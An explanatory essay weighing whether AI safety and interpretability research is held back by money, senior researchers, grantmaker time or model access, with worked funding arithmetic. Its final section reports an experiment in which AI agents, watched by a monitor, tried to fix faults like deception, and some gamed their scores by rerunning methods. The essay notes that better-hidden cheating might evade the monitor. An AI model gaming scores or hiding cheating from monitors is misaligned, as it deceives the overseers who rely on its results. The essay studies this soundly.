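| $10 million | 7 | 40 | 28 | 28 |
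| $5 million | 6 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| $6 million | 6 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

With a budget of $5 million, the same institute would be short of money, and another $1 million would let it hire four more people.

Higher pay can attract more supervisors, but slowly. Suppose the institute uses an extra $1 million a year to offer two new supervisors $500,000 each, and they need a year to leave their current jobs. The institute gains nobody in the first year. From the second year it has eight supervisors, who can guide 32 people, and it can pay the eight new researchers from the idle $4 million. The extra $1 million then adds eight researchers, twice as many as it would have added if spent on researchers' salaries.

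The six existing supervisors may ask for the same pay. If they earn $300,000 now, matching the offer would cost $1.2 million a year, which the institute could still afford. It would be a more serious problem if the new supervisors left another interpretability group, because that group would lose guidance for eight people and the field as a whole would gain nothing. A funder who wants to solve a shortage of supervisors by offering higher pay therefore needs to know where they would come from and how soon.

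### How the diagnosis changed

In the late 2010s, 80,000 Hours said that AI safety lacked suitable people more than money, because a few large donors were willing to fund more good work than they could find. That became harder to argue in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. People behind the exchange had financed the FTX Future Fund, which had promised grants to AI safety researchers, among others. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its commitments.

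The shock was large because the field has few donors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, estimates that Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety. One donor's failure or change of mind can therefore create a shortage of money within weeks, while the supply of experienced researchers changes much more slowly. The shortage of people persisted after FTX collapsed. The same review cites a 2023 account of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller charity, struggling to process applications because its fund managers left so quickly.

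By 2024 the discussion had turned to which kinds of people were missing. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, Ryan Kidd reported on 31 interviews that MATS held that winter and spring with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. MATS sorted researchers into "iterators", who run experiments quickly on an established research agenda, "connectors", who create new agendas, and "amplifiers", who manage people and projects so that others can do more. It found that safety organisations with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted iterators, while those with 10 to 30 wanted amplifiers most. This fits the example of the institute, since a growing group runs short of people to manage its researchers. About 18 months later, Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that training amplifiers was the easiest improvement the field could make.

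In 2026, two grantmakers argued that the shortage was now in funders' own staff. Julian Hazell (2026) wrote in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that funders were missing good opportunities because they had too few staff to assess them. Six weeks later, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, posting as lukeprog (2026), wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but depended on a tiny number of advisers to find places for it.

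### What rejected applications can prove

People who think the field lacks money usually point to how many applicants funders turn away. The Alignment Project funded at most 7.5% of its applicants, and nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request for information about AI Forge.

But a low success rate doesn't show that more money would have produced good research. Imagine two funds that each receive 800 proposals and can pay for 60, a success rate of 7.5%. At both funds, the weakest winner scores 82 out of 100. At the first, the next 40 proposals score between 78 and 81, so money for 40 more projects would buy research almost as good as the weakest winner's. At the second, the best rejected proposal scores 45, so the same money would buy 40 poor projects.

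A funder could settle whether money or talent is the binding constraint by publishing scores for the proposals just above and just below the funding cutoff. It could also follow up with the best rejected applicants. If most of them did the work anyway with another funder's money, the field lost little. If they dropped work that reviewers had liked, the case for a bigger budget would be strong. Neither kind of evidence is public for interpretability calls.

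The Alignment Project's shortlist gives a slightly better measure than the full pile of applications. Its staff had developed full proposals with 101 teams and then funded 60. If the other 41 had each received the average award of £450,000, the additional cost would have been

41 × £450,000 ≈ £18.5 million.

This is a rough estimate of how much more the fund could have spent on proposals its staff already considered promising. It may be too high, since some shortlisted proposals probably turned out to be weak, or too low, since the institute may have kept the shortlist small to suit its budget. The estimate also covers every subject in the fund, and the institute hasn't said how many of the 41 teams wanted to work on interpretability.

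Scott Alexander, a writer and occasional temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, argued more directly for money in a comment under Muehlhauser's post. He named five organisations he thought could use an extra $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and the journalism funder Tarbell. If temporary grantmakers could find such gaps in a month or two, he could not see why Coefficient Giving needed more staff before filling them. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most within the past year.

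Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation may still have a funding gap. It may want money from other funders so that it doesn't depend on one. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't reassess every grantee every few months. It may be waiting in a queue. Or it may be able to put more money to good use, but Coefficient Giving has more useful ways to spend that money.

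Each of these looks like a shortage of money to the organisation, but the queue and the missed reassessment come from a shortage of staff at the funder. A larger endowment would not fix either. At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund rejected or delayed, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. His team worked on AI governance, so this doesn't tell us how many interpretability proposals were rejected or delayed for the same reason, but it does show that a funder can reject many proposals while it still has money.

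The case that money is the binding constraint is probably strongest at universities. A new professor with a good idea and two capable students can supervise the work herself, but she needs funding for salaries and computing time. Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to grant a billion dollars for AI work in 2026, but that money may not reach her. Coefficient Giving's governance team was already moving staff away from open applications and towards projects it chose itself.

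### Experienced research leads

MATS Research made the best-documented case that the field is short of experienced people. In the last quarter of 2025, it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. They said that many talented junior researchers were entering the field but that there were too few senior ones to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality of the work suffers, even when an organisation has the money to hire more.

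An organisation whose supervisors are fully occupied has no time for recruits who need much help, or for mistakes that take months to fix. It therefore looks for people who can already set their own direction, and relies on recommendations from colleagues who have worked with them. References from professors carry little weight because professors tend to praise all their students highly. Junior researchers without the right contacts then struggle to get the experience they need to become senior.

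The figures from training programmes fit this account. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, on the growth of MATS. Open Philanthropy first gave the programme $250,000 in 2019, and it began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Cohorts now have around 100 fellows, and the admission rate is 4 to 7%, which implies about 1,400 to 2,500 applicants per cohort.

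Other fellowships are even harder to enter. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a finding from its author's own unpublished research. The author nevertheless expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete such fellowships in 2026. If all of them took research jobs and each supervisor could guide four, they would need

2,000 ÷ 4 = 500 to 2,500 ÷ 4 = 625 supervisors.

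In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Marcus Abramovitch extended an earlier estimate to put the whole field at about 1,400 full-time workers. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was probably too low, since the earlier estimate missed people in companies and universities. But even if the field were twice that size, it could hardly find 500 new supervisors in a year.

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, and that 10% of those who took part before 2025 founded organisations in the field. This suggests the field can absorb good junior people. It doesn't show how many would have entered the field without MATS, because MATS rejects more than 90% of applicants and so picks people already likely to succeed. The results are also hard to generalise to shorter or less famous fellowships.

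The interviews also have weaknesses. MATS Research chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and describes its report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS also trains researchers and depends on donations, so it benefits if donors believe that the field needs better training. However, the interviewees considered junior researchers plentiful, and MATS adds to that supply, so the report's main conclusion serves its interests less than it might have.

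Interpretability laboratories have another reason to want experienced leads. When researchers agreed that sparse autoencoders were the way forward, a laboratory could give a new researcher a well-defined improvement to make. Google DeepMind's disappointing result in 2025 removed much of that agreement, so somebody now has to decide which method to spend the next two years on. Most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected people who can create a new research agenda to become more valuable within two years.

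### What unfilled posts can prove

An unfilled post, like a rejected proposal, is ambiguous evidence about whether money or talent is the constraint. The job may pay too little, be tied to one city, or require a visa that the best candidate can't get. Some large organisations in the MATS interviews could have used more people but had internal limits on headcount. Many employers would also rather leave a post empty than hire someone they have doubts about.

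Coefficient Giving's search for grantmakers gave confusing signals about whether talent is scarce. In May 2026, Muehlhauser wrote that the organization had extended its deadline because too few people had applied, and that its searches often ended with fewer hires than planned. A commenter later posted a rejection email, apparently from the same search, that mentioned over 1,500 applications. Several readers concluded that the shortage was not real.

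It need not have been. Suppose 50 of 1,500 applicants would do the job well, and the employer has 15 posts. A lenient selection test passes 70% of the suitable people and 2% of the others:

0.7 × 50 = 35 suitable and 0.02 × 1,450 = 29 unsuitable.

Nearly half of those who pass would be unsuitable. An employer whose managers have no time to correct hiring mistakes will use a stricter test. If that test passes 20% of the suitable applicants and 0.2% of the others, the employer hires ten suitable people and about three unsuitable ones, and leaves two posts empty. It then reports a shortage, although it rejected 40 people who could have done the work.

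In this invented case the applicants exist, but the employer lacks a reliable way to recognise them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even the best methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. A longer trial might help more than another advertising campaign. Some organisations in the MATS interviews suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates as longer fellowships.

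The evidence of a real shortage would be stronger if employers had raised pay, accepted people from other fields, and still could not fill the posts. Muehlhauser offers a little evidence of this kind when he says that there is often no acceptable replacement for a candidate who declines an offer. But several commenters asked why he didn't lower his hiring standards, given that he expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He again answered that managers' time is scarce, which makes the constraint managers rather than grantmakers.

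### Grantmakers' time

Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He called this a low-confidence estimate that had taken him 20 minutes. He also expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. At exactly $1 billion, each would be responsible for

$1 billion ÷ 60 ≈ $17 million to $1 billion ÷ 30 ≈ $33 million.

A shortage of grantmakers works much like a shortage of supervisors. Suppose a foundation has $120 million and three grantmakers who can each place $30 million a year. That leaves $30 million unspent. Another donation would only add to this amount, while a fourth grantmaker could place all of it. Hazell adds that donors give more when they trust somebody to spend the money well, so a new grantmaker may increase the total donated as well as the speed of spending.

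Abramovitch doubted that grantmaker capacity was so limited. His figure of 1,400 workers comes to 28 for each of about 50 grantmakers, and many of those workers are employed by companies or governments and never need a grant. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has only about three organisations to look after. Renewing an established grantee's funding should also be quick.

The grantmaker who replied to him thought this was the wrong ratio, because what matters is the number of people who could be working on AI safety if somebody found and funded them. Coefficient Giving increasingly identifies a missing project, looks for a founder and helps set it up, which takes much more staff time per dollar than judging an application. Jake Mendel, who handles technical grants there, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by writing funding calls or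 persuading researchers to take up a subject.

Aaron Scher, another commenter, pointed out that the case for more grantmakers then depends on whether this active approach works. A foundation with plenty of money and many strong applicants can fund more of them with its existing staff. If strong applicants are few, which he thought closer to the truth, more grantmakers help only if they can create good projects that would not otherwise exist. He had not seen strong enough evidence to be confident that they can. MATS's growth from a student side project is a good example of what early money can do, but funders pick their best examples after the fact. A fair test would follow every founder Coefficient Giving recruited, including those whose projects failed.

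Funders can also spend less time on each grant. Hazell, in a comment under Muehlhauser's post in June 2026, thought that the field's grantmakers were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. Coefficient Giving's technical team had tripled its staff in a year, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had grown from four grantmakers to ten. Grantmakers' time is a real limit, but managers can relax it by accepting more risk or by hiring for a year, so it is unlikely to last as long as a shortage of senior scientists.

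In interpretability, grantmakers' time matters most for research that doesn't fit an existing call. Once Schmidt Sciences or DARPA has published a list of problems, a small staff can judge many applications against it. But a researcher with an unusual idea that fits no call needs someone at a foundation to understand it well enough to argue for it.

### What companies and investors pay

If experienced people are the main shortage, they should be expensive to hire, and they are. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid human researchers $150 an hour to propose ideas. Over a 2,000-hour year, that would come to $300,000, about four times MIT's minimum postdoc salary. The paid researchers had an average of only 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety. A fee for a day's work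 is usually higher than the equivalent salary, so the ratio exaggerates the difference between permanent jobs. But a university would still have to compete with that hourly rate for a few hours of such a person's time.

A $1 million grant pays for just over three researcher-years at $300,000 a year, before benefits and overhead. The earlier calculation gave 10.7 researcher-years for postdocs on the minimum salary, with no overhead. A call that budgets for postdocs can therefore be generous to junior researchers and still fail to attract anyone who could lead them.

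Investors have competed for the same people. Goodfire raised $7 million in its first round in 2024, according to 01net's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box*. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* reported the next round, of $50 million, in April 2025, and the company raised another $150 million in February 2026. The three rounds total $207 million, about five times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its 2025 call.

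Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and the company recruited others from OpenAI and from universities. Goodfire says some of them put academic careers on hold. Money can evidently attract experienced leads within a year or two, as in the institute example. But most of these people were already doing research elsewhere, so the number of experienced interpretability researchers grew by less than the number Goodfire hired.

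In November 2026 the price rose again. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The two companies did not agree on a sale. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reported that Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers.

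An offer at four times the previous valuation is evidence that at least one executive at a leading developer badly wanted interpretability expertise and thought it hard to build in-house. It is weaker evidence that the expertise works, since a buyer in a crisis may pay for something unproven. Other sums in the same story are modest. IT之家 reports that Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire's 2025 round, 2% of the $50 million raised, though Dario Amodei described mechanistic interpretability at the time as among the best bets for making AI systems understandable.

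Because of this spending, public and charitable funders will rarely outbid companies for established leads. They can get more for their money by helping people become leads, through longer fellowships or a first university post, than by competing for people companies already want. The benefit would take several years to arrive, which is a serious drawback for anyone who shares Amodei's timeline.

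### Compute and access

In 2025, David Bau and his co-authors asked the US government for dedicated compute, while Amodei thought much interpretability work doesn't need huge amounts of it. Both can be right, because the amount needed depends on the model. A laptop is enough to study a small network that does modular addition, but a laboratory would need 15 Nvidia H200 processors just to hold a trillion-parameter model in memory. In February 2026, Goodfire described a system for recording internal values from a model of that size, and few university groups could build such a system.

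Compute is largely a funding problem, since a laboratory with enough money can rent processors, but using them also takes engineering skill. MATS Research found that organisations wanted people who could navigate large shared codebases, and recommended giving trainees access to computing clusters so that they could practise. Shared services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric reduce both the money and the engineering needed.

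Neither a grant nor a larger staff can secure access to closed frontier models. Bau and his co-authors were the main advocates of such access in 2025, and a November 2026 agreement supports their argument. OpenAI announced that Goodfire and three evaluation organisations (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) would place researchers inside the company. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's staff will see internal signals from training, and that outside assessors may, depending on the project, examine saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. They can also question the engineers responsible.

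No funding call described so far has offered its grantees comparable access. Goodfire will use it to look for unexpected behaviour while a model is still in training, which outsiders with public model files can do only for models they train themselves. But the findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Goodfire has said only that it will gradually publish some of them. A university group that depends on publishing might find such terms hard to accept, even if OpenAI offered them.

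The binding constraint therefore depends on the organisation and the research it wants to do. An established safety organisation with a loyal funder is most likely to be short of senior researchers. A new university group is more likely to be short of money, and anyone investigating why a closed frontier model misbehaved first needs its developer's permission. Across the field, the evidence points most clearly to a shortage of experienced leads, mainly because interviews, hiring behaviour and prices are all consistent with it. That shortage would quickly limit what an extra million dollars could achieve if it were spread over many small projects for junior researchers, but the same sum could do a lot for a capable lead who has no funder.

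### Whether automated researchers can replace staff

A shortage of people would matter less if AI systems could do the research. Anthropic has tested this on alignment problems. In the first experiment, reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude looked for ways to use weak models to train stronger ones. The August study then had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

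For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results its fellow agents had posted.
2. It wrote a short paper proposing a training method, before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also based on Claude, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one H200.
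5. A separate program scored the model on several tests of the fault and checked that its general abilities had not collapsed.
6. The agent posted the result and tried again.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvement also appeared on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared these results with ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The human ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

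The difference in cost is striking. An agent used about $4 of computing through Anthropic's interface per hour. Five agents working for 48 hours on each of the seven faults would cost

7 × 5 × 48 × $4 = $6,720,

compared with up to 28 × 8 × $150 = $33,600 for the people. The agents' figure leaves out the processors that trained and tested the models, and the salaries of those who designed the experiment.

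The comparison favoured the agents, which could try something, see the score and try again about 150 times per fault, while the human researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it did. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on general abilities. Researchers who could see the results might have corrected this. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest.

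The check on general abilities was also loose. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten faults, and on five of them by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100. The methods still passed because the test was too small to distinguish such drops reliably from chance. Of the 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating, mostly rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these became a reported result, but a model that tried harder to hide its cheating might have avoided detection.

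None of this was interpretability research. The agents sometimes used white-box techniques. When working on flattery, they adjusted a model's internal values to produce better training examples, but nobody asked them to explain why the model flattered its users. The study worked because tests could quickly score each fault, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

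Some interpretability work has scores of this kind. A deception detector can be scored on whether it catches more cases than a second language model does, so agents could soon try hundreds of detectors for a project like those in Schmidt Sciences' pilot. But there is no agreed score for an explanation of how a network works. Agents could produce thousands of these explanations, and people would have to decide which were true. Cheaper agents would therefore worsen the shortage of experienced judgement. If a senior researcher needed one hour to check each of 1,601 proposals, the checking would take 40 weeks of full-time work.

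Hiring managers told MATS Research that they had noticed something similar in programming. Senior engineers recognise and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer junior people to run experiments within two to five years. If employers stop hiring junior people, the field will train fewer supervisors, who are already in short supply, unless funders pay for junior posts that laboratories don't strictly need.

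Where results can be scored clearly, the limit moves from people to compute and access. Anthropic has published the software that ran its agents, so a university group can now use it on open models if it can pay for the computing. In a final experiment, a weaker Claude model had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Only Anthropic could have run that experiment, because nobody else has the early version.
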